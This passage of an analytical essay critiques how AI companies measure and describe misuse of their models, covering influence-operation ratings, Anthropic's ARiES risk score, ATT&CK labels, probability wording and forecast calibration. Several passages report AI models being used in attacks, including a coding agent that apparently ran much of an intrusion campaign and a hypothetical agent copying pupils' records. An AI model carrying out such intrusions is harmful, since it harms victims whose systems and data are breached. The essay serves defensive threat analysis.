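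OpenAI warned that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Press coverage can confirm that a hoax circulated without proving who started it, so an analyst has to establish that the operation started the hoax before counting the coverage towards its rating.

LKM Company is almost the opposite case. Its operators used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for roughly 70 invented news sites. About 70 matching accounts on X promoted the sites, and more than 250 others posted comments. AI did much of the work, but the articles drew little visible engagement, and Anthropic put the operation in Category 2.

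| | Dark Clark | LKM Company |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout category | 5 | 2 |
| Main use of AI | Internal reports | Writing and rewriting articles |
| AI's share of published content | Apparently small | Apparently large |

A Bolivian official worried about foreign interference should care more about Dark Clark, while an AI company deciding which safeguards to improve would probably learn more from LKM. A newspaper report that AI misuse had reached "level 5" would mislead readers about what ChatGPT did.

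LKM's low rating also partly reflects how early Anthropic acted. An AI company may see an operation while its operators are still preparing material, whereas a social network usually sees it after they publish. Anthropic writes that it disrupted LKM before the network could build an authentic audience. A Category 2 rating can therefore mean that nobody was interested or that the company acted quickly. Analysts could distinguish these cases by recording how long the operation had been publishing before the ban.

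OpenAI concludes from its 30 operations that those that place content in real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible and useful to editors, but an operation's Breakout Scale category can't serve as independent evidence for it, because publication in mainstream media is itself the test for Category 4. OpenAI would need another measure of reach, such as readership.

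### How Anthropic calculates ARiES

Hacking operations don't spread through communities, so the Breakout Scale can't rate them. Anthropic introduced ARiES in June 2026, in the paper by Guru and colleagues on 832 banned accounts. The total is the sum of three parts:

ARiES = threat + vulnerability + impact

| Part | Points | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | How clear the actor's bad intent is, technical sophistication, signals from threat intelligence, attempts to evade detection |
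| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model is able to enable the harm requested, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0 to 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' view of the actual or potential consequences of AI's involvement |

"Vulnerability" here means what Anthropic's model can do and how the actor reaches it, rather than the usual security meaning of a weakness in the victim's system. Direct programming access and coding agents such as Claude Code get the most points for interface because they let the actor automate actions.

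Claude grades technical sophistication from the actor's prompts and use of tools. It judges the expertise the work requires, the operator's skill, how far the tools are custom-made, and how deep the capability goes. Automated classifiers also provide input to the impact part, and investigators judge the consequences.

Security staff more often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack with a missing ingredient fails. Guru and colleagues add instead, because they wanted to know which cases deserve defenders' attention, and multiplying would hide some of them. They give two examples. A beginner with no bad intent might accidentally produce an attack program that spreads by itself while experimenting with a coding agent. Or someone with obvious bad intent might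 build working malware that, as far as Anthropic knows, hasn't yet harmed anyone.

The published formula isn't enough to recalculate a score. Guru and colleagues don't give the number of points for each ingredient, such as intent or evasion. They also don't give the instructions Claude follows when it grades, or the cut-offs they use to sort the totals into low, medium, high and critical tiers.

The formula also has no baseline. It scores "how far the model is able to enable the harm", and Claude's score would be the same if a free model could do the job equally well. The impact part covers consequences "attributable to AI's involvement", which implies a comparison, but the paper doesn't explain how investigators estimate what would have happened without AI. Guru and colleagues sometimes describe the score as a measure of how much AI helped, and elsewhere as a measure of how concerning a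 case is. The second description fits the formula's components better, because a case with a skilled and hostile actor can get most of the threat points before Claude has given any help.

### What the 832 scores showed

The rise from 33% to 56% in the share of accounts at medium risk or above could come from a modest change in scores if many accounts sat just below the medium tier. For example, if the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average would need to rise by about 6 points on the 100-point scale to produce that increase. The true spread may be different.

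Better detection could produce the same result even if the actors did not change. Suppose 600 low-risk and 600 riskier actors are active in both halves of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk actors and 100 of the riskier ones, so riskier actors make up 33% of those caught. After its detectors improve, it catches 200 and 255, and the riskier share rises to 56%.

Newer models may also have raised the scores. If a later Claude is better able to carry out the same harmful request, the vulnerability part of the score should go up. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would be little evidence of whether attackers had become more ambitious.

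The strongest evidence of a real change in behaviour is the shift in which techniques were used. In the second half of the year, searching a victim's system for user accounts became 8.9% more common, and automated copying of data out of a network rose by 6.2%. Developing malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing by 8.6%. This suggests a move from preparation to work inside networks. These figures don't depend on how Anthropic awards points, though they are limited to what Anthropic was able to detect.

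The paper reports how two signs that analysts usually rely on correlate with the risk score, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly. Technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques an actor used had a correlation of 0.27 with the full score. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that each pair of measures has in common, about 8% and 7%. An analyst who knows that an actor is skilled, or uses many techniques, therefore learns little about the rest of the risk score.

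Guru and colleagues also ranked the accounts again without sophistication, the part of the score that Claude grades. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order. This suggests that Claude's grades of hackers' skill don't determine which accounts rank highest. It doesn't show that the grades are right, and the paper has no similar check for the classifiers or the investigators' judgments.

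The clearest mark of a high-risk actor was *lateral movement*, which means moving from one computer to others in the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, about ten points more than the others. Some of that gap may come from the scoring method, because Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement and similar activities "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". A fairer test would use a measure outside the score, such as confirmed damage to victims.

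Coding agents and programming access earn the most points for interface, yet actors who used only the chat window had risk profiles statistically indistinguishable from those of actors who used only the other tools. Either the interface accounts for few points, or the chat users made up the difference in other parts of the score. Readers could tell which if they had the point values.

GTG-1002 scored 100 but used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk actors. The median was 16. Anthropic concluded that counting actors' techniques "underplays how dangerous they really were".

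A score of 100 requires the maximum in every part, including all 30 points for impact. Most of the group's attempts to break in failed, so the impact points must reflect what the operation might have done as well as what it did. Because 100 is the highest possible score, if a later group used the same methods and stole ten times as much, ARiES could not score it any higher.

### Two invented cases with the same score

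In the first case, an experienced spy uses the chat window to improve well-hidden malware. Anthropic knows of no victim. In the second, a teenager with little skill tells a coding agent to break into a school's computers, and the agent copies the pupils' records.

| | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spy | 32 | 18 | 10 | 60 |
| Teenager | 8 | 30 | 22 | 60 |

The first case calls for warning governments and searching for victims. In the second, Anthropic should alert the school and find out why the agent agreed to help. A reader who has only the two totals can't tell which response is appropriate.

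Multiplying the three parts wouldn't solve the problem. If each part is expressed as a fraction of its maximum, the product is about 0.16 for the spy and about 0.14 for the teenager. Any formula that reduces three judgments to one number will give some very different cases nearly the same result. The simplest remedy is to publish the three parts next to the total.

If OpenAI wanted to score UTA0388, a phishing group that used its models, in the same way, it would have the prompts and its own investigators, but not Anthropic's safety classifiers, internal threat intelligence or instructions for grading sophistication. If it asked one of its own models to grade the hackers' skill, that model might be stricter or more lenient than Claude. Even if OpenAI built a score with the same three headings, a 60 from OpenAI might correspond to a 45 or a 75 from Anthropic. An outside researcher would have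 even less to work with, because almost every input comes from private records. By contrast, anyone who can connect an operation to its posts can check its Breakout Scale rating.

Scoring accounts individually can also hide how dangerous a group is. If Anthropic separately scored the accounts of the Korean-language operators OpenAI described, each might look fairly harmless, although the group would not.

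Guru and colleagues don't report any test of whether two investigators would give the same account the same score, or whether Claude would grade the sophistication of the same account the same way twice. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because Anthropic already has hundreds of scored accounts that a second team could rate without seeing the first scores.

### Technique labels

Threat reports also classify hacking by technique, and readers can easily mistake a long list of techniques for evidence of severity. MITRE ATT&CK divides attacks into *tactics*, the attacker's immediate aims, and *techniques*, the ways of achieving them. For example, stealing passwords is a tactic, and copying them from a computer's memory is one technique for it.

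Anthropic's team summarised what each account had done, extracted the techniques and matched them to entries in the ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics. The most common tactic was avoiding detection, which 84.4% of the accounts used Claude for.

An ATT&CK label records that a technique was used. "Phishing" covers both one clumsy email to a student and ten thousand convincing ones to a ministry. It applies whether or not anyone clicked, and whether a model only drafted the email or an agent also sent it and used the stolen password. ATT&CK also has no entries for the behaviour that set GTG-1002 apart, such as an AI agent running a whole attack or changing course without asking a person. Anthropic is discussing additions with MITRE. New entries would let analysts record that an agent directed an attack, but analysts would still need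 other evidence to judge the damage.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) gives an idea of how much other evidence is needed to estimate risk. Its nine risk models break attacks into ATT&CK steps. For each model, human experts and AI systems simulating experts then estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm results. A computer simulation combines the estimates and their uncertainty.

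A simplified calculation shows why the labels can't replace those estimates. Suppose ten groups each make five attacks a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $100,000 of damage per success. The expected damage is 10 × 5 × 0.02 × $100,000 = $100,000 a year. If AI doubles the number of groups, the attacks per group and the success rate, the expected damage rises to $800,000 a year, though every attack could have the same ATT&CK labels as before.

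OpenAI's categories, which grew out of the names Microsoft proposed in 2024, describe how an actor used a language model. In June 2025, OpenAI listed the activities of people running a deceptive job application scheme, including the automated writing of false résumés, and matched each to a category from its "LLM ATT&CK Framework". Anthropic's similarly named "LLM ATT&CK Navigator" maps misuse onto MITRE's catalogue and adds the ARiES score. OpenAI's categories have no severity score, so "LLM-assisted social engineering" applies equally to UTA0388's phishing emails and to a campaign that empties a thousand bank accounts.

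## Words for likelihood and confidence

Neither the Breakout Scale nor ARiES records how sure the analyst is. Threat reports convey this with words such as "likely", "we assess" and "high confidence". Intelligence agencies learned long ago that colleagues can agree on such a word and still mean different things by it.

In March 1951, an American intelligence estimate warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who was on the board that approved the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days after it appeared, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the planner, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.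 This was the board's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered whether its members had really agreed with one another over the previous five months.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They first assigned odds to eleven expressions, but soon decided that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. They then started with the odds instead and settled on five grades.

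| Kent's term | Chance | Leeway, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

Kent reserved "possible" for things that might happen but whose odds nobody could estimate, and he banned adjectives in front of it, as in "serious possibility". He also disliked "appears", "seems" and "suggests", because writers use them to hint at a judgment without committing to it.

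Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", thought the scheme gave language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers were poets too and wouldn't notice the care he had taken. Kent admitted this was true and said he deplored it. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate.

### The American and British scales

The American and British governments now each have a scale of the kind Kent wanted. The American scale is in ODNI's directive on analytic standards, and the British one, the Probability Yardstick, is in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

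| US terms | US band | UK term | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | about 55–75% |
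| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Adjacent American bands share an end point, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British bands have gaps between them, which add up to about 30 percentage points. The gaps matter less than their size suggests, because an estimate rounded to the nearest 5% always falls in a band unless it is exactly 50%, for which British analysts have no standard term.

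The two scales differ most just below 50%. A 40% chance is "unlikely" in Washington and a "realistic possibility" in London, so a minister who read both reports could easily think the two services disagreed. Kent had noticed that a 30% chance of something dreadful deserves attention, but a busy reader who sees "unlikely" will move on. The British term avoids this problem, though it may sound a lot like "serious possibility" to an American who doesn't know the Yardstick.

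The words also change meaning over time. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) compared the American scale with the one British Defence Intelligence then used, and found that they differed on every term. On that British scale, "realistic possibility" meant 25% to 50%, so it covered a 30% chance, which is called "unlikely" today. The current British and American scales nearly match at both ends.

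*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares the scales of several other organisations. "Likely" means 60–90% for NATO and 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science. A chance of 85% is "likely" on NATO's scale but "very likely" on the American scale.

### Why confidence is a separate judgment

Both governments make analysts state likelihood and analytic confidence separately, because readers use them for different decisions. Suppose two analysts each see a 70% chance that a hacking group will return, one after watching it for three years and the other based on one anonymous tip. A ministry that must act today should treat the two estimates alike, but one that can wait a week for more evidence has much more reason to wait if it has only the tip. The UK government describes confidence as the soundness and stability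 of the foundations of a likelihood judgment.

British analysts choose between high, moderate and low confidence using an evaluation tool that covers the information they have, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They then add a statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where they can, what would reduce it. In a threat report, a company might have high confidence in a judgment if it had its own logs, a victim's confirmation and had seriously tried to test other explanations. It might have low confidence if its only evidence was one account's choice of language and the operation was still going on.

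ODNI's directive is less specific. Confidence may be based on the logic and evidence behind a judgment, including the amount and quality of the sources, and on the analyst's understanding of the topic, but the directive doesn't define the difference between high and moderate confidence.

A 2019 paper from the National Intelligence University, a US government institution, recounts the long history of that omission. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which proved badly wrong, stated confidence levels without explaining them. Congress then required agencies to express uncertainty properly. The first version of the directive, in 2007, called for a level of confidence but did not define one. Most agencies adopted the same three words but disagreed about the criteria. All of them gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also counted the assumptions an analyst had made, the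 difficulty of the question, or the risk that someone was deceiving them.

Senior readers complained that they couldn't follow sentences containing both likelihood and confidence terms. In 2013, the official responsible, Robert Cardillo, told analysts working on the most senior products to put the two in separate statements, and the rule became part of the directive in 2015. According to the National Intelligence University paper, the confusion continued, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. One of the paper's options was to drop confidence levels altogether.

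Part of the difficulty is that judgments of likelihood and confidence draw on the same evidence. The paper gives the example of an analyst who writes that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, then adds that confidence is low. It calls this combination nonsensical, since weak evidence can't justify near-certainty about something so unusual. A forecast that Sylvania almost certainly won't invade tomorrow is easier to defend on weak evidence, because invasions are rare. So low confidence doesn't always rule out an extreme probability, but readers should ask what the probability is based on.

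### How people understand the words

Ho and colleagues tested whether intelligence analysts understand the terms as the official scales define them. They asked 34 Canadian analysts how well each probability from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten, fitted eight common phrases. On average, the best fit for "remote chance" was 23%, though the American band stops at 5%. The best fit for "almost certainly" was 83.5%, well below the American minimum of 95%. The analysts also barely distinguished "remote chance" from "very unlikely".

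The researchers used these answers to draw up a new scale that matched each probability to the phrase that fitted it best. They then tested all the scales on 27 British analysts. The analysts' understanding of the phrases fell within the new scale's bands 79% of the time, compared with 56% for the British scale then in use and 53% for the American one. For most phrases, their understanding was closer to the American definitions than to their own service's.

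These groups are small, and the 79% partly reflects the width of the new scale's bands, which were generally wider than the British ones and wider than the American ones at the extremes. Wider bands include more answers but are less informative. Still, the results give good reason to doubt that defining a word in a directive changes how people understand it, even among professionals.

The general public does worse. In another part of the same research, Britons and Australians read sentences from an IPCC report with the panel's conversion table available. The Britons' best estimates fell within the official range only 27% of the time, and the Australians' only 25%. The panel defined "very likely" as more than 90%, but the ranges the researchers derived from American readers' answers began at 65% or 75%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes a larger study of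 the IPCC's words, with samples from 24 countries and in 17 languages, in which readers took the terms for high likelihood to mean lower probabilities than the panel intended, and the terms for low likelihood to mean higher ones.

If readers of threat reports interpret these terms as readers of climate reports do, they will take "very likely" to mean less likely than the analyst intended, and "very unlikely" to mean more likely. Climate is an imperfect guide because people's politics influence how they read about it, but their opinions about AI companies may well influence how they read threat reports in a similar way.

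### Printing the numbers

The IPCC readers had a table of definitions and mostly didn't apply it, so a table at the back of a company's report may not be enough. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) observe in *Verbal probabilities* that people often ignore such guidelines. In an experiment with 924 people, they compared four ways of presenting the American terms and their percentages. One put the range in brackets straight after the words, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

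*On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a re-analysis of their data, also reports an experiment in which 1,202 people read an invented intelligence assessment based on NATO's scale. Each person saw only words, words with numerical ranges, or only ranges. Readers' understanding matched the scale significantly better in the two groups that saw ranges than in the group that saw only words.

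The order of the word and the number may also matter. The European food-safety guidance *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes research on four ways of expressing the same chance. When people read that an outcome was "unlikely", or "unlikely [20% chance]", they tended to picture an outcome at the very end of the possible range or even beyond it. With "20% chance [unlikely]", their answers were spread fairly evenly around the correct one. Whichever part came first had the most influence, which is a reason to put the number first.

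The British government still prefers words in its assessments. It argues that a figure such as 55% would look too precise, since most intelligence judgments don't come from quantitative data. This is a fair objection to a single figure but a much weaker one to a range. An analyst who writes "likely" under the Yardstick has already committed to roughly 55–75%, so printing the range adds no precision. Numbers can still be ambiguous, though, and Ho and colleagues point out that readers may take a figure to mean "at least", "at most", "about" or "exactly" that much.

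The other common objection is that people prefer words. Dhami (2018) notes that people generally prefer to express their own uncertainty in words, and Ho and colleagues call the preference overwhelming. But this evidence is about people giving judgments, and those receiving them may want something else, as did the planner who asked Kent for odds. Writers also have a self-serving reason to avoid numbers, since a number makes it easier to show later that they were wrong. Ho and colleagues mention this motive when discussing courts, where lawyers explain "reasonable doubt" with more vague phrases.

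According to an article published by the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in two of its main product lines in January 1976, with letters for confidence in the sources. It later discontinued the trial, but some of its later products still gave chances out of ten or percentages, so the agency had evidently found them usable. Dhami, Mandel and colleagues (2015) concluded in *Improving Intelligence Analysis With Decision Science* that the usual verbal methods are ineffective and that agencies should explore numbers wherever feasible. The numbers may still prove wrong, but nobody can check a forecast's accuracy when it gives the likelihood only in words.

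### The words in threat reports

In an October 2025 report, OpenAI wrote that one scam centre was "highly likely" in Myanmar, another operation was "very likely" from Nigeria, and several more were "likely" from Cambodia. These could be three degrees of likelihood or two, because many analysts treat "highly" and "very" as the same. The report's summary and its case studies on hacking and scams don't define the terms.

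That report also uses "likely" for claims about where people were, what a criminal did with code after leaving ChatGPT, and what a phishing group gained from the model ("likely fewer language errors"). OpenAI could check the wording of the phishing emails in its logs, but it had to guess how the group would have written them without help.

Anthropic's report of September 2026 uses "we assess" for at least three kinds of statement. The first identifies a person: the company assessed that a man in Bangui was the local media coordinator for a Russian influence organisation. The second forecasts, without a probability or date, that more actors will adopt AI frameworks for more sophisticated attacks. The third rates severity, as when Anthropic writes that it "would assess" an influence operation as Category Four. Kent had listed "we believe" and "we estimate" as equivalents of "probable", about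 75%, but readers could not apply that rule to all three of Anthropic's uses.

The phrase "high confidence" can also be unclear. Anthropic wrote "we assess with high confidence" that people using Claude had passed their work to Russian state media, which then published it. Anthropic had found a Sputnik Africa post that matched Claude's text exactly, and had confirmed that one piece was broadcast. For the rest of the work, readers can't tell from the phrase whether Anthropic thinks publication was probable or nearly certain. A clearer version would report these findings as facts and give the likelihood that the rest was published.

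Anthropic has also described the same attribution in two ways. In November 2025 it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind GTG-1002. In September 2026 it called the case "a suspected state-sponsored campaign". The second phrase may be looser shorthand, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic had become less sure. ODNI requires American analysts to explain how a major judgment agrees with or differs from what they published before, which Anthropic could have done here in one clause.

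The hacking case studies in Anthropic's September report contain no key to the report's terms either. Other organisations provide one, including some in the same field. The Center for Internet Security's *Words of Estimative Probability, Analytic Confidences, and Structured Analytic Techniques* sets out the likelihood terms the Center's cyber analysts use, following the American directive, and adds that they often write "high" instead of "very". UK Defence Intelligence has explained its terms to people who follow its public updates on the war in Ukraine. Under the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards*, analysts who depart from the Yardstick's vocabulary should explain what they mean.

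*Communicating Uncertainties in CTI Reporting*, from FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, offers a ready-made model for threat reports. It recommends giving likelihood and confidence for each judgment, in separate sentences. In its example, analysts state that a named actor was likely responsible for a theft of data, and then that they have moderate confidence in this conclusion.

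Shared definitions would help most where companies build on one another's findings. Dhami warns that when agencies rely on earlier reports, misunderstandings about uncertainty can compound. Suppose an AI company writes that its banned accounts "likely" belong to a known hacking group, and a security firm has written that the group "likely" works for a government. If each "likely" means 55–80%, and the second judgment doesn't depend on the first, the chance that both are true is between about 30% (0.55 × 0.55) and 64% (0.80 × 0.80). A journalist who combines the reports and writes that the accounts "likely" belong to government hackers in that group may be making a claim with a less than 50% chance of being true.

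### A verdict rewritten

OpenAI's October 2025 report gives its verdict on the phishing group UTA0388 twice, with different degrees of certainty. Near the start of the case study, it says the operators "appear to have" mainly sought incremental efficiency. By the end, it says they "sought" it. The second passage also replaces "no evidence" that the model enabled anything beyond public techniques with the statement that it "did not introduce novel offensive capabilities". That statement is a conclusion that depends on how much OpenAI's investigators could see, whereas the earlier wording only reports what they found.

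A version that separates likelihood from confidence might read as follows. The confidence levels and the percentages, which follow the American scale, are invented because only OpenAI's analysts know what they believed.

> Our logs show that the operators mostly asked for phishing emails in three languages and for help with routine code. There is an 80–95% chance (very likely) that our models gave them no technique beyond those already described in public. We have moderate confidence in this judgment because we could examine what our models produced, but not how the operators combined it with other tools. There is a 55–80% chance (likely) that our models helped them work faster. We have low confidence in this judgment because we do not know how long the same tasks took them before. Records from an earlier campaign would help.

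The rewritten verdict, unlike the original, shows that OpenAI had fairly good evidence about techniques but much less about efficiency, the subject of its best-known phrase. The evidence about techniques was better because OpenAI could compare the model's answers with public sources.

### How sure is not how severe

Even the rewritten version leaves out how much faster the hackers worked. "Likely" and "moderate confidence" describe the analyst's knowledge, and both could apply to a saving of ten minutes or ten months. A high likelihood also doesn't make a finding important. An analyst might be 95% sure that one hacker did $100 of damage and think there is a 10% chance that another will do $1 million. The expected losses are $95 and $100,000, yet the first case gets the stronger word on either government's scale.

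"Serious possibility" may have misled people in 1951 partly because "serious" can describe either the odds of an invasion or its consequences. "Serious threat" and "significant risk" have the same double meaning in a report on AI misuse.

"Incremental" therefore needs its own definition, with a quantity and a baseline. A company might call the gain in an operation incremental if the model cut the time for the work by less than half, compared with the best free model. An analyst could then write that there is a 55–80% chance that the gain was incremental, and an analyst at another company would know what that meant.

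The experiments on probability words suggest how to choose the cut-off. Ho and colleagues' method would also work for "incremental". Researchers could show analysts from several companies a range of speed-ups, from 1.1-fold to 20-fold, and ask how well the word describes each. If OpenAI's analysts stopped using it at twofold and Google's at fivefold, the companies would know how much their usage differed before they tried to agree on a scale.

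## Whether analysts' probabilities match what happens

If every company defined "likely" as 55–80%, readers would know what analysts meant by the word, but not whether the events analysts called likely happened 55–80% of the time. Checking that requires a record of past forecasts and their outcomes, which most intelligence organisations don't keep, as Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*. Researchers have compiled a few such records, with conflicting results on whether analysts are overconfident or underconfident.

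### The Brier score

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of probability forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An analyst who says 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

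A poor score can have more than one cause, so researchers split it into parts:

B = variance − discrimination + calibration error

The variance depends only on the events. If a share p of them happen, the variance is p(1 − p), which is largest when half of them do. To get the other two parts, researchers group the forecasts by stated probability and calculate how often the events in each group happened. *Discrimination* measures how well analysts tell events that happen from those that don't. It is the average squared gap between each group's rate and the overall rate. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's rate and the probability the analyst stated.

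Suppose Anna and Ben each forecast whether 20 banned hacking groups will return within a year. Anna gives ten of the groups an 80% chance each and the other ten a 20% chance each. Ben gives the same ten 100% and the rest 0%. Eight of the first ten groups return, as do two of the other ten.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discrimination | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.04 |
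| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Ben knows as much as Anna about which groups will come back, but he is overconfident. He would also have scored 0.20 if he had been too cautious and said 60% and 40%. A colleague who said 50% for all twenty groups would have been perfectly calibrated, because half of them returned. But that colleague would have scored 0.25, and the forecasts would not have helped anyone decide which groups to watch.

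### The record of intelligence analysts

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) is one of the largest public studies of real intelligence forecasts. It analysed 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by fifteen analysts covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government's strategic intelligence unit. The analysts attached numerical probabilities to their forecasts in internal versions of their reports, and two experts from outside the unit later judged what had happened. The study found that 94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The Brier score was 0.074, which is variance (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016).

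The analysts were mainly underconfident. Events they called likely happened more often than they had predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident about questions that were harder or mattered more to policymakers, which suggests that they became cautious when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Mandel and Barnes then tried to correct the forecasts after the fact, using a formula that pushes each probability away from 50%:

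t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

With a = 2.2, a forecast of 75% becomes about 92%. The correction needs no new analysis, and it cut the typical gap between the stated probabilities and what happened from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. But Mandel and Barnes chose 2.2 because it worked best on these same forecasts, so it would probably help less with new ones. They also advise other agencies to study their own forecasts before copying the correction. If an agency's analysts were overconfident, like Ben, the correction would make their errors worse.

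The scores may partly reflect how easy the questions were. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that 96% of the forecasts covered less than a year and that more than half earned a nearly perfect score of 0 or 0.01. A weather forecaster in Phoenix, where the weather hardly varies, will get a better Brier score than an equally good one in St Louis. Experts did rate the questions' difficulty, but in hindsight, when a war that never broke out may seem to have been unlikely all along. The score also treats a false alarm and a missed event as equally bad, although Tetlock and Mellers note that the public would not praise analysts whose only error was missing World War III.

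Mandel and Barnes tested the first of these objections in a larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They reasoned that if easy questions explained the good results, the analysts should have done best where they were nearly certain. But the nearly certain forecasts discriminated less well than the others between events that happened and events that didn't, and the reports' most prominent judgments were as accurate as the rest. This weakens the objection, although comparisons within one set of questions can't show how hard the whole set was. The analysts were again underconfident.

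In the follow-up, Mandel and Barnes could code only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts for scoring. They had to leave out the other 1,609, or 44%, largely because of imprecise language. When they treated all the omitted forecasts as forecasts of 50%, the analysts still did much better than guesswork. But an agency or a company could improve its apparent record by being vague whenever it was unsure.

American reports have done worse, at least in the one direct comparison with a *prediction market*, where people trade shares in possible outcomes and the price serves as a probability. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, drew 99 questions from 41 reports and put them to a market open only to intelligence staff. The reports gave their forecasts in words, so five experienced analysts estimated the probability each one implied. These estimates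 were off by 0.416 on average, compared with 0.302 for the market. Of the 24 events to which the reports seemed to give a 60–80% chance, only eight happened. Of the 22 in the 40–60% range, two did.

Mandel (2019) argues in *Too soon to tell* that Stastny and Lehner's study can't show that the market beat the reports. The five readers gave their own forecasts before reading each report, and their estimates of what the report implied correlated with those forecasts at 0.52. Their own forecasts were also about as accurate as the market's. Some of the measured error may therefore have come from readers guessing what the writers meant.

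Mandel's criticism is convincing, but it makes the study's result on disagreement between readers more important. On 22 of the 83 questions for which at least two readers gave estimates, those estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more. If professional analysts disagree that much about what a report predicted, nobody can score its writers fairly. Mandel and Irwin also found, in the Canadian data, that accuracy fell substantially when readers interpreted the words in their own way.

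The strongest evidence of overconfidence comes from a survey in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025). It asked 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners how likely various statements were to be true. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 57% of the time, and statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to everything. The officials did have some knowledge, since the statements they thought likelier tended to be true more often. But as with Ben, overconfidence lowered their scores, here by enough to cancel out most of the benefit of what they knew.

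The officials answered 30 to 40 questions in a sitting, without research or review, whereas the Canadian analysts had weeks to work and managers who checked their forecasts. That may explain much of the difference. But Friedman also cites a study of 199 American judgments about nuclear proliferation. Those judgments came from formal estimates and were still quite overconfident at first, though they improved over time. An AI company therefore can't assume that its investigators err in the same direction as the Canadians, and would have to track how accurate their forecasts are.

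### What rounding to words costs

Even a well-calibrated analyst loses some accuracy by replacing a number with a word. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured this loss using 888,328 forecasts made by 1,832 volunteers in a tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community's research agency. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of a band and calculated how much the Brier score worsened. They did this with the seven American likelihood bands, then with three bands for low, moderate and high confidence, and finally with two bands for phrases such as "we assess", which show little more than that the writer thinks something is true.

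| Average increase in Brier score | Seven bands | Three bands | Two bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.7% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| "Superforecasters", the top 2% | 6.1% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Rounding hurts the best forecasters most because their forecasts contain the most information. Someone who gives a 98% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.0004. If an editor rounds the forecast to 83.3%, the middle of the top third, the score rises to about 0.028, which is 70 times higher. The absolute change is small, so the percentages for superforecasters make the loss look larger than it is. But a government deciding whether to act on a warning may care a great deal about the difference between a 2% and a 17% chance that the warning is wrong.

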